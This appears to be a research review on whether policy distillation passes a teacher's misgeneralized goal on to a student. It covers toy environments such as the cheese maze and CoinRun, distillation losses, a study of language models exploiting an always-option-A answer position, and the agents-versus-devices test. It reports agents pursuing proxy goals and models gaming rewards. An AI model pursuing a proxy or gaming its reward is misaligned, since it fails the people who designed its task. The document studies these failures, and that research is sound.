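# Do distilled students inherit a teacher's wrong goal? Tests in toy environments

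## Learned goals, proxy goals and distilled students

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If a teacher has learned a wrong goal, its student may learn that goal too. This is hard to test in large language models because nobody can say with much confidence which goals the teacher has. It is easier to test in some small video games and gridworlds (worlds made of square cells, through which an agent moves one cell at a time), where agents reliably learn a wrong goal and researchers know beforehand which goal it will be.

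### The mouse and the cheese

Suppose a neural network steers a mouse through a maze that contains one piece of cheese. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for every possible move. This rule for turning situations into moves is the *policy*. The designer writes a *reward*, a number that the mouse collects on reaching the cheese. In *reinforcement learning*, the mouse attempts the maze a very large number of times, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more probable. The network never receives a description of what the reward is for.

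A mouse that practised in a single maze could memorise the turns, so designers have a program generate the mazes, with the walls in different places each time. Each layout is a *level*, and "procedurally generated" means only that a program, rather than a person, drew it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a mouse to find cheese in a modified maze game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with generated levels. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they later put it in random places, the mouse still found its way through mazes it had never seen, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Moving the cheese is an example of *distribution shift*, a change between the situations in training and those that come afterwards.

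Why the corner? In training, going to the cheese and going to the corner were the same thing. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise by treating a goal as nothing more than a reward function $R$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ under that goal is

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]$$

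A policy's expected return in a level is the total reward it earns, averaged over chance, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The reward that $R$ gives at step $t$, written $r_t$, may depend on the state $s_t$, the action the policy takes there and the state that follows. The *intended goal* is to reach the cheese, and the *proxy goal* is to reach the corner. Discounting makes a quick success worth more than a slow one, so the best policy for either goal takes a shortest route. When the cheese is in the corner, the two goals therefore require the same moves and earn the same reward. Heading for the corner reduces the reward for the intended goal only in a *distinguishing level*, where the cheese is somewhere else.

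Because the reward cannot determine which goal the mouse learns, the outcome depends on *inductive bias* and on accidents such as the network's random starting values, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data. Langosco and colleagues expect the mouse to learn the proxy when the proxy is easier to learn, for instance because it relies on simpler features or is rewarded more often. A corner that never moves is plausibly simpler to learn than an object that the network must first find in the picture.

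### Wrong goal, failed skill or bad reward

A mouse that does badly in a new maze may have learned a wrong goal, or its skill may have failed, so that it bumps into walls or runs in circles whatever its goal. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot through a three-dimensional world. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a *capability failure*. They caused the other kind by leaving the view alone and swapping the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent steered around the obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot and collected one penalty after another. Its score ended up well below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

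Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly written reward. Langosco and colleagues note that unwanted behaviour scores highly under a misspecified reward, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse in the corner would score well while doing what nobody wanted. But the designer correctly rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese, and the same reward would apply in the new mazes.

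Throughout this work, "goal" describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues ask whether a model's behaviour in some setting can be viewed as solving a task, and they don't require the model to have desires or an inner representation of a goal. But they do require, unlike Langosco and colleagues, that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Inferring a goal from behaviour takes careful tests, since a mouse that ends up in the corner might just have a habit of going up and right.

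### Copying a teacher

Someone who has one trained mouse and wants a second can train a new network to do what the old one does, rather than rewarding it for getting cheese. The old network is the teacher and the new one is the student, which need not receive any reward. The literature has several names for this, including imitation learning and policy distillation. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) groups these two together on the ground that they are not fundamentally different. Their training signals do differ in detail, though, and those details affect what a student can learn.

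*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest version. The teacher plays, a program records $N$ pairs of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the teacher took there, and the student trains on the recording. Write $\pi_S(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the student gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_S(a_i\mid s_i)$$

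For each recorded state, the loss is higher when the student gives the teacher's actual move a lower probability. If the mouse stands at a fork, the recorded move is "right", and the student gives "right" a probability of 0.6, the loss is $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. It falls to zero as the probability rises to 1. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the same loss for language agents and cautions that the learner sees only the expert's choices and never finds out where the other choices would have led.

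*Soft-label distillation* uses more of what the teacher network computes. At the fork the teacher may give "right" 0.9 and "up" 0.1, and the student trains to match both numbers. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at a single state in a form that, with $\pi_T$ for the teacher's probabilities, becomes

$$-\sum_{a}\pi_T(a\mid s)\log\pi_S(a\mid s)=H(\pi_T)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

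The left side is the cloning charge again, this time for every possible action and weighted by how likely the teacher was to take it. The right side splits the charge in two. $H(\pi_T)$ is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how undecided the teacher is, and the student cannot change it. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

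$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's action probabilities is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Suppose that at the fork the teacher gives "right" 0.9 and "up" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.551, of which 0.325 is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities and 0.226 is the divergence, which training can remove.

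Neither loss determines which states the student trains on. If they all come from the teacher's runs, the student gets no guidance about states the teacher never visits, and a single mistake can take it to one. Song and Zheng cite a classic worst-case result in which a small imitation error $\epsilon$ on the teacher's states can make the accumulated cost over a run of $T$ steps grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$. The problem is worse when the teacher is nearly deterministic, because such a policy visits only a small part of the environment (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019, *Distilling Policy Distillation*).

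*On-policy distillation* lets the student do the walking. The student plays, and the teacher supplies the right answer for each state the student gets into. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, use a loss of this form for language models, where a state is the prompt plus the text so far and an action is the next token:

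$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}\left[\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Another loss uses runs that the student produces. It sums the divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities over the steps of each run, then averages over runs. The student's distribution now comes first in the divergence, so the loss heavily penalises making moves to which the teacher gives low probability, whereas the soft-label loss heavily penalises neglecting moves that the teacher favours. At the fork, this loss is 0.311. A student that can match its teacher exactly brings either divergence to zero, so the direction matters mainly for students that cannot.

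Czarnecki and colleagues compared training on states from the teacher's runs with training on states from the student's own runs, using 1,000 randomly built gridworlds of 20 by 20 cells. Training on the student's own runs gave a closer match to the teacher in the states the student visits. In practice people often combine the two. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), students for an air hockey robot first learn from 20,000 recorded teacher episodes, then play for themselves while the frozen teacher relabels every step. Those labels are single actions, not probabilities, so the choice of whose states to use is separate from the choice of label type.

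In the maze, a student that leaves the teacher's path in a training level reaches new squares, but the cheese is still in the corner.

### Why anyone asks

Developers now train many models on the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese language models, describes training specialists by reinforcement learning in separate domains, then using more than ten of them as teachers for a single student. This on-policy distillation entirely replaced the further round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks used in the previous generation. Companies also distill one another's models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, and reported that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models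 to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). If imitation passes on goals, a wrong goal that one model learned from its rewards could appear in models that never trained on those rewards.

Whether imitation can do this is disputed. One camp links pursuing goals to optimising reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classes a pre-trained language model, which has learned only to predict text, as not goal-directed because it does not act to bring about a preferred state of the world. A forum post, *Pre-training vs Reinforcement Learning*, bases a safety proposal on a similar idea. Developers would train a capable model by reinforcement learning, collect its successful runs, filter out the deceptive ones, add the rest to the training data and pre-train again. The aim is a system with the skills but no values of its own. In the maze, this would mean recording the first mouse's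 successful runs, discarding the mouse, and training a new one on the recordings.

The opposing argument is that to predict where a goal-seeking mouse will go in a maze new to both of them, an imitator seemingly has to work out where the target is and how to get there, as the mouse would. An imitator that can do this is in effect pursuing the goal, and one that cannot will be of little use outside its training data. This is a good reason to doubt that the forum proposal would remove goals along with the reward. It is a weaker basis for predicting which goal the student learns, because recordings of a mouse that always finds its cheese in the corner are equally consistent with the cheese and the corner as its target.

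A close match in training also doesn't settle whether a student has inherited its teacher's goal, because that depends on how the student behaves on unfamiliar problems. Wang and colleagues gave a small language model arithmetic-style reasoning problems, trained a teacher from it by reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, and distilled that teacher into a student that started from the same base model. On problems of that length, the student gained 93–96% of the teacher's improvement over the base. On problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither had trained on, it gained 76–86%. The experiment concerns skill and has no proxy goal, but it shows a student matching its teacher closely on familiar problems and less closely on longer ones.

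A student of the corner-seeking mouse could turn out in one of three ways. It may inherit the teacher's goal and go competently to the corner of new mazes, wherever the cheese is, because that is what the teacher pursued. It may copy only the teacher's moves, repeating them in situations that look familiar and getting lost in others, with no recognisable goal. Or it may competently pursue whichever target its own inductive bias favours among those that fit the recordings, regardless of the teacher's goal.

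These outcomes are hard to tell apart because a new network trained directly on the cheese reward in the same mazes may well become a corner-seeker too, as the first mouse did without a teacher. A distilled student that runs to the corner could therefore have learned that goal from its teacher or from the mazes. A further question is whether, given the same levels and the same network, a distilled student pursues the proxy goal more often than a reward-trained one, less often, or about equally often. A developer faces the same question when choosing between distilling an old model and training a new one on reward.

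## Environments in which the intended goal and the proxy come apart

Testing whether a student has inherited its teacher's goal requires training levels where the intended goal and the proxy lead to the same behaviour, and test levels where they lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues built the first such environments for goal misgeneralization in 2022, partly from ideas that Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had posted on a forum in 2019. According to Langosco and colleagues, the training levels must vary enough that the agent learns a general skill instead of memorising moves, and a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Even then the agent may learn the intended goal, so a researcher has to train a teacher and check which goal it learned.

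### When two goals part

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later worked out exactly when two goals part. They describe an environment without any reward: its levels, states and actions, the starting positions, and what each action does. The goal comes separately, so a researcher can score one policy in one maze under both goals. Write $R$ for the intended goal and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. A level $\theta$ is *non-distinguishing* if

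$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

The condition is that every policy that earns the most for the proxy in a level also earns the most for the intended goal. This holds when the cheese is in the corner, so training in such a maze can never penalise a mouse for taking the best route to the corner.

The condition is not symmetric between the intended goal and the proxy. If walls seal off the cheese in the middle of the maze, no policy can earn reward for the intended goal, so all policies tie for best under it, including those that go to the corner. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, even though the cheese is not in the corner. If walls instead seal off the corner and the cheese is within reach, all policies tie for best under the proxy. Some of those policies ignore the cheese, so the level is distinguishing.

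How much the proxy costs also matters. A level is *$C$-distinguishing*, for some number $C\ge 0$, if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\not\subseteq\left\{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\right\}$$

An environment is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy scores more than $C$ below the best possible score for the intended goal. Suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse, and the discount factor is 0.999, as in both groups' experiments. The best possible score is $0.999^{19}$, or about 0.981. A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there scores 0, so the maze is $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.981.

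The mouse gets proxy reward only for its first visit to the corner, so what it does afterwards doesn't affect its proxy score. If the corner is 15 steps away, a mouse that goes there first and reaches the cheese on step 45 gets the same proxy score as one that stays in the corner, and it also scores 0.957 for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing because at least one policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the intended goal there, but others may not. A researcher who records only whether the mouse ate the cheese would conclude that this mouse was pursuing the intended goal.

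When $C$ is zero, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger $C$, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy in them reduces performance on the intended goal, but by at most $C$.

A fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the levels used after training are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. In the 2022 cheese maze, $\alpha$ was exactly 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues vary $\alpha$ using two programs that generate levels. One puts the cheese in the corner and the other puts it anywhere, and each training level comes from the second program with probability $\alpha$.

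The sorting is only approximate, because both programs place walls at random and the walls sometimes cut off the cheese, leaving the maze unsolvable. This happens in about 18% of the mazes with cheese in the corner and about 7% of those with cheese anywhere. The real $\beta$ of the test mazes is therefore a little over 0.9, and even a perfect cheese-seeker fails in some of them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a newer formal account that considers training as a whole instead of a single level. Training is ambiguous if it cannot distinguish the training objective from a substantially different one. The accompanying lemma is that ambiguous training *may* produce an agent that misgeneralizes.

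### Kinds of proxy

Langosco and colleagues sort their environments by what the agent pursues instead of the reward: a direction, a location, a misleading visual feature, or an object that is useful only as a means. Shah and colleagues describe a fifth case, in which the agent follows a partner agent.

The environments also differ in how well the proxy matches the intended goal in training. The match is perfect if pursuing the proxy doesn't reduce performance in any training level, and partial if it reduces performance so little that the agent still does well. With a partial match, the teacher's pursuit of the proxy can already show in training, for instance as a needless detour, and a distilled student could learn it from that behavior.

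| Environment | Source | Training levels | Test levels | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Kind of proxy | Match in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Langosco and colleagues | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere within reach | Get the coin | Move right | Direction | Perfect |
| Cheese maze | Langosco and colleagues | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Place | Perfect |
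| Yellow-line maze | Langosco and colleagues | One yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | Visual feature | Perfect |
| Keys and Chests | Langosco and colleagues | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Instrumental object | Partial |
| Monster Gridworld | Shah and colleagues | Episodes of 25 steps | Episodes of 200 steps | Collect apples, avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Instrumental object | Partial |
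| Spheres with a partner | Shah and colleagues | Partner takes the right order | Partner takes a wrong order | Visit spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Another agent | Perfect while the partner is present |
| Cheese in the Corner | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Place | Perfect if $\alpha=0$ |
| Cheese on a Dish | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Visual feature | Perfect if $\alpha=0$ |
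| Keys and Chests (gridworld) | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Instrumental object | Partial |

### Directions and places

CoinRun is a side-scrolling game from the same suite as the cheese maze. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching the coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles well.

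It is less clear whether the coin influenced the agents at all. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so both groups compared their agents' results with those expected if the coin were invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than expected. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin. Both agents mainly pursue the proxy, but the second would be a better teacher for a study of inheritance, because a student of the first might learn a little of each goal.

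Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading for the right-hand wall or simply going right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so CoinRun counts as a direction proxy.

In the cheese maze, the proxy is a location, the top-right corner. During training, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, and tried region sizes from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

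The forum post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines a network trained with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five region of the maze. Many channels in the last convolutional layer (a channel is a group of units that detect the same pattern across the image) can be read simply as directions, such as "go up" or "go left". These directions lead to the cheese when it is inside the region, but often lead to the top right when it is outside.

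This network's proxy is closer to "go to the top right, and take the cheese if it is there" than to "sit in the corner", which would have received no reward in most of its training mazes. Anyone using the network as a teacher would need to include that condition when writing down its goal. Otherwise a student that copied it perfectly would seem inconsistent, because it would go to the cheese in some mazes and ignore it in others.

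Cheese in the Corner is the gridworld version, in which the network receives three grids of yes-or-no values, for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, instead of a cartoon picture. The maze is 13 by 13, each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, and the mouse has 128 steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored the trained mice on the proxy reward, which they never used in training. When distinguishing levels were absent or rare in training, the mice did well in mazes with the cheese in the corner. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, they earned little reward for the cheese but a lot for the corner, so they could still navigate. Standard reinforcement learning kept producing this result until about a tenth of the training levels were distinguishing.

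The gridworld also needs little compute. Training for 200 million steps takes about 40 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU, while Langosco and colleagues needed roughly 30 hours per run on an older V100. A study of inheritance has to train many teachers and several students for each, so it may only be practical with the shorter training time.

### Objects that look right or come in useful

In the yellow-line maze, the line appears in a random place each time, so the agent cannot learn to rely on its location. In the test, the agent can choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose by colour rather than shape, taking the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

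This may not be a wrong goal, because the agent never met a gem or a red line in training, and the reward it received was equally consistent with "lines" and "yellow things". Langosco and colleagues say it counts as goal misgeneralization *if* the designer meant the agent to collect lines. It is the weakest of their four examples of an agent going wrong, but it may still suit a study of students well, because both targets are visible objects and the agent has to go to one or the other first. The preference for colour is not general. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape tended to outweigh colour in their mazes.

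In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse must choose between the cheese and the dish when they are apart, because touching either ends the level. It can't visit the dish first and eat the cheese later, as it could with the corner. This set-up alone doesn't favour the dish, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish's position on six of the network's input grids and the cheese's on only one. When they marked the dish on a single grid, even standard training was fairly resistant to the proxy at small values of $\alpha$. The extra dish grids made standard training much more prone to it.

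An experimenter can therefore adjust how strongly the network favours the proxy by changing the number of dish grids, without changing the levels or the reward. If a student had fewer dish grids than its teacher and still went for the dish, its own inductive bias would be a less likely explanation.

In Keys and Chests the proxy is a means to the reward. The agent needs a key to open a chest, each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. In the original version, chests are plentiful in training and keys are scarce, so an agent does well by collecting every key it can find. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the edge of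 the screen. They suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it collects keys more often than it opens chests.

Pursuing the proxy reduces return much less here than in the cheese mazes. In the gridworld version, suppose a mouse makes a 40-step detour for spare keys before it opens three chests. With a discount factor of 0.999, its return falls by about 4%, unless it runs past the 128-step limit and loses chests altogether. A student could therefore hoard keys and lose little reward, so counting keys is more informative than measuring return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted keys in test levels with only three chests, where a mouse carrying more than three keys is collecting too many.

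Monster Gridworld changes only the episode length. The board is 14 by 14 squares and starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster when it has no shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had little chance to learn when to stop collecting shields. In the test, they collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. They did not ignore apples completely, and Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal somewhere between the intended one and always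 preferring shields. The agents trained on 100 steps had seen boards without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

This environment is awkward for testing students because the two goals can be told apart only after the agent has destroyed the monsters, and an unskilled student might never get that far. Its low shield count would then reflect a lack of skill, whatever its goal. Starting the test on a board without monsters would avoid the problem.

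Tree Gridworld, also from Shah and colleagues, is less suitable. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. As it gets better at chopping, it cuts down all the trees, and it learns to leave some standing only after a long stretch of almost no reward. There are no separate test levels and the agent never stops learning, so an experimenter would have to freeze a copy at the right moment to get a teacher with the wrong goal.

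### Other agents as proxies

The agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres came from an earlier project on how artificial agents learn from others, which nobody had designed to produce a wrong goal. This is unusual, because Shah and colleagues say they built many of their examples to show the failure. They add that such examples provide little evidence of how common it is. That limitation matters little for a study of distillation, because the experimenter wants a teacher that reliably has the wrong goal.

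During training, the expert partner dropped out at random partway through some episodes, and the agent had to remember the order and finish alone. The agent earned reward only for its own visits to the spheres, not for staying close to the partner, but it was also trained to predict where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn. It could also see its past rewards, so it had enough information to detect that the new partner was leading it to the wrong spheres.

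An agent that relies on another agent does not always have a wrong goal. In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent moves according to the position of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that trained agents learned to use the opponent's position to work out how to return the ball. The opponent is a cue here. If a change in the opponent's movements made the agent miss the ball, the agent would have lost a skill, but that would be no reason to say it was now pursuing the opponent.

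### Environments from 2025 and 2026

Newer test suites offer many more games but usually don't name a wrong goal that an agent might learn. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in *JAXtari* so that researchers can edit the rules in a few lines of code. They trained agents on the original games and tested them on altered ones, such as a version of the platform game Kangaroo with the ladders moved. The games run fast enough for an agent that learns from the screen to complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

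Their main measure is the change in score between the original game and the altered one. A score can fall because the agent has the wrong goal or because its skills fail in the altered game, and some alterations change the reward itself, turning a bonus into a penalty. To use one of these games to test whether students inherit a wrong goal, a researcher would first have to propose a specific proxy and show that the agent pursues it competently.

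In DistShift, a small lava-crossing gridworld, the likely proxy is obvious, but training is too uniform. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses it as a case study in goal misgeneralization, with human-readable decision trees as policies. In training, the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves, while in the test both move. A policy can solve the training level by following a wall, without pursuing any target. Its failure in the test would then show only that wall-following no longer works, not that it had learned a wrong goal. Varied training levels, which Langosco and colleagues call for, guard against this problem.

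Some gridworlds for language models look similar but test for badly written rewards rather than misgeneralized goals. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turns an older set of safety gridworlds into text. The agent trains on one reward, and a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. If the agent scores well on the training reward and badly on the hidden one, the training reward was badly written.

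*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to Keys and Chests. Its language-model agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. In another version of the grid, a goal-like object with no use still systematically influenced where the agent went. The suggested reason, which is plausible, is that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. But nobody controlled that training, and without a known training rule the environment cannot provide a teacher whose wrong goal is known beforehand.

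The nearest language-model counterpart to CoinRun uses school mathematics problems. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 problems into multiple-choice questions and trained small open models on them by reinforcement learning. The reward was right on every question, but the correct answer was always option A, so "choose A" always matched the intended goal. For the test, they shuffled the options on 135 new questions. In the terms used for the mazes, "choose A" is a place proxy with $\alpha=0$.

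Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time in the test and got about 26% right, which is close to chance. After training on the same questions with the options shuffled, it got about 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but size alone did not explain which models did so. Anyone who wants a teacher with the wrong goal would therefore have to check each model after training.

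The written reasoning sometimes reaches the right number before the model picks A, which is evidence that the ability survives, even though choosing A takes no skill and could be called a habit. How often this happens is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 19% of test answers when measured by comparing the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, but 66% when judged by a language model. Mishra and colleagues also began training with answers that were only a letter, so a model could learn the position rule before it had to write any reasoning.

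A student trained on such a teacher's answers would see both the teacher's reasoning and the letter it chose. On the training questions A is correct, so sound reasoning and the position rule lead to the same choice. The answers would reveal the rule only where the teacher reached a wrong number but still chose A.

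## Telling which goal a policy pursues

A student can inherit a goal only if its teacher has one, so an experimenter must first establish what the teacher pursues. The same method must also work on the student, which may have no training reward and no components left over from reinforcement learning. The method therefore has to rely mainly on how the two policies behave in the same levels.

The quickest check is to score a student for the corner as well as the cheese, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their reward-trained mice. But in the more open mazes, a mouse that only has a habit of moving in the corner's direction can also score well for the corner.

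### Agents and devices

A more formal test starts with whether it makes sense to describe a policy by a goal at all. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by mechanism and others by purpose. Physics predicts a falling stone well, and a wish to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. It is easier to describe a strong Go-playing network as trying to win than to list its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("heat when it is cold") and its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple to describe.

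Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps what a system has observed directly to what it does. An *agent* is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually makes one of the best moves for reaching it. The experimenter lists many possible devices and many possible goals, gives each a prior weight, and calculates how probable the observed path is under each. In the notation of Langosco and colleagues, who adopted the test, the two weighted averages, or mixtures, are

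$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\tau$ is the path, $R$ is a reward function standing for a goal, $d$ is a device and $\eta$ is the prior weight. If agent and device are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

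In a gridworld both averages are easy to compute. For each possible goal, a program computes the best moves from every cell. It then averages the path's probability over all values of $\epsilon$, under a model in which the agent makes a best move with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move otherwise. If a path has $T$ moves and each is the only best move for a goal, its probability under that goal is $1/(T+1)$. The devices in this test react only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move. If a device is in the same situation $n$ times and makes the same move each time, out of four possible moves, the device average is $6/[(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)]$.

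Results usually appear as negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation. When Orseau and colleagues moved a marker in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored 18.0 and the agent explanation 37.5. When the marker went straight to a balloon, the device explanation scored 18.2 and the agent explanation 11.3. The agent explanation also scored better when the marker took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because few simple reactions would have got it there.

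Langosco and colleagues used the test to define goal misgeneralization, which occurs when a policy earns a low reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. They checked the definition on four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 gridworld, with each path starting at a random square.

| Case | Path | $-\ln p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\ln p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of agent |
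|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest route to the target, which is in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest route to the usual square, although the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Up to 50 random moves, joining a memorised route if it crosses one | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest route to the target, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

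The test classifies the misgeneralizing walker as an agent just as firmly as the robust one. A second calculation can estimate which goal the walker has, since the probability of each goal $R$ given the path $\tau$ is proportional to $p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$. An experimenter could run both calculations on a teacher and its student in the same levels, using only their paths.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths to resemble the behaviour of their trained mice and of a policy that had memorised one route, rather than taking them from trained networks. The list of possible goals also included every accessible square and the moving target, so it always contained the right answer. In a more complex game, it is hard to write a sensible weighted list of goals, and the computation soon becomes unmanageable.

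The verdict also depends on which devices are on the list. A goal-based explanation easily beats a device that reacts only to the next cell. If the list included every rule that maps observations to moves, it would include every neural network, and the verdict would depend mostly on how the experimenter weighted simple rules against complicated ones.

One explanation can also beat the other and still fit the behavior poorly. Guessing at random among four moves for 50 steps would score $50\ln 4$, or about 69, so neither explanation of the capability failure does better than guessing. The two scores are therefore worth reporting alongside the final probability.

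A policy that changes its goal partway through a run can also make the test give the wrong answer. One of Orseau and colleagues' markers headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation's 64.5 (lower is better), but it scored 30.3 when they allowed the goal to switch. Langosco and colleagues left switching out, but a test would need to allow for it if a mouse starts towards the corner and then turns aside for nearby cheese.

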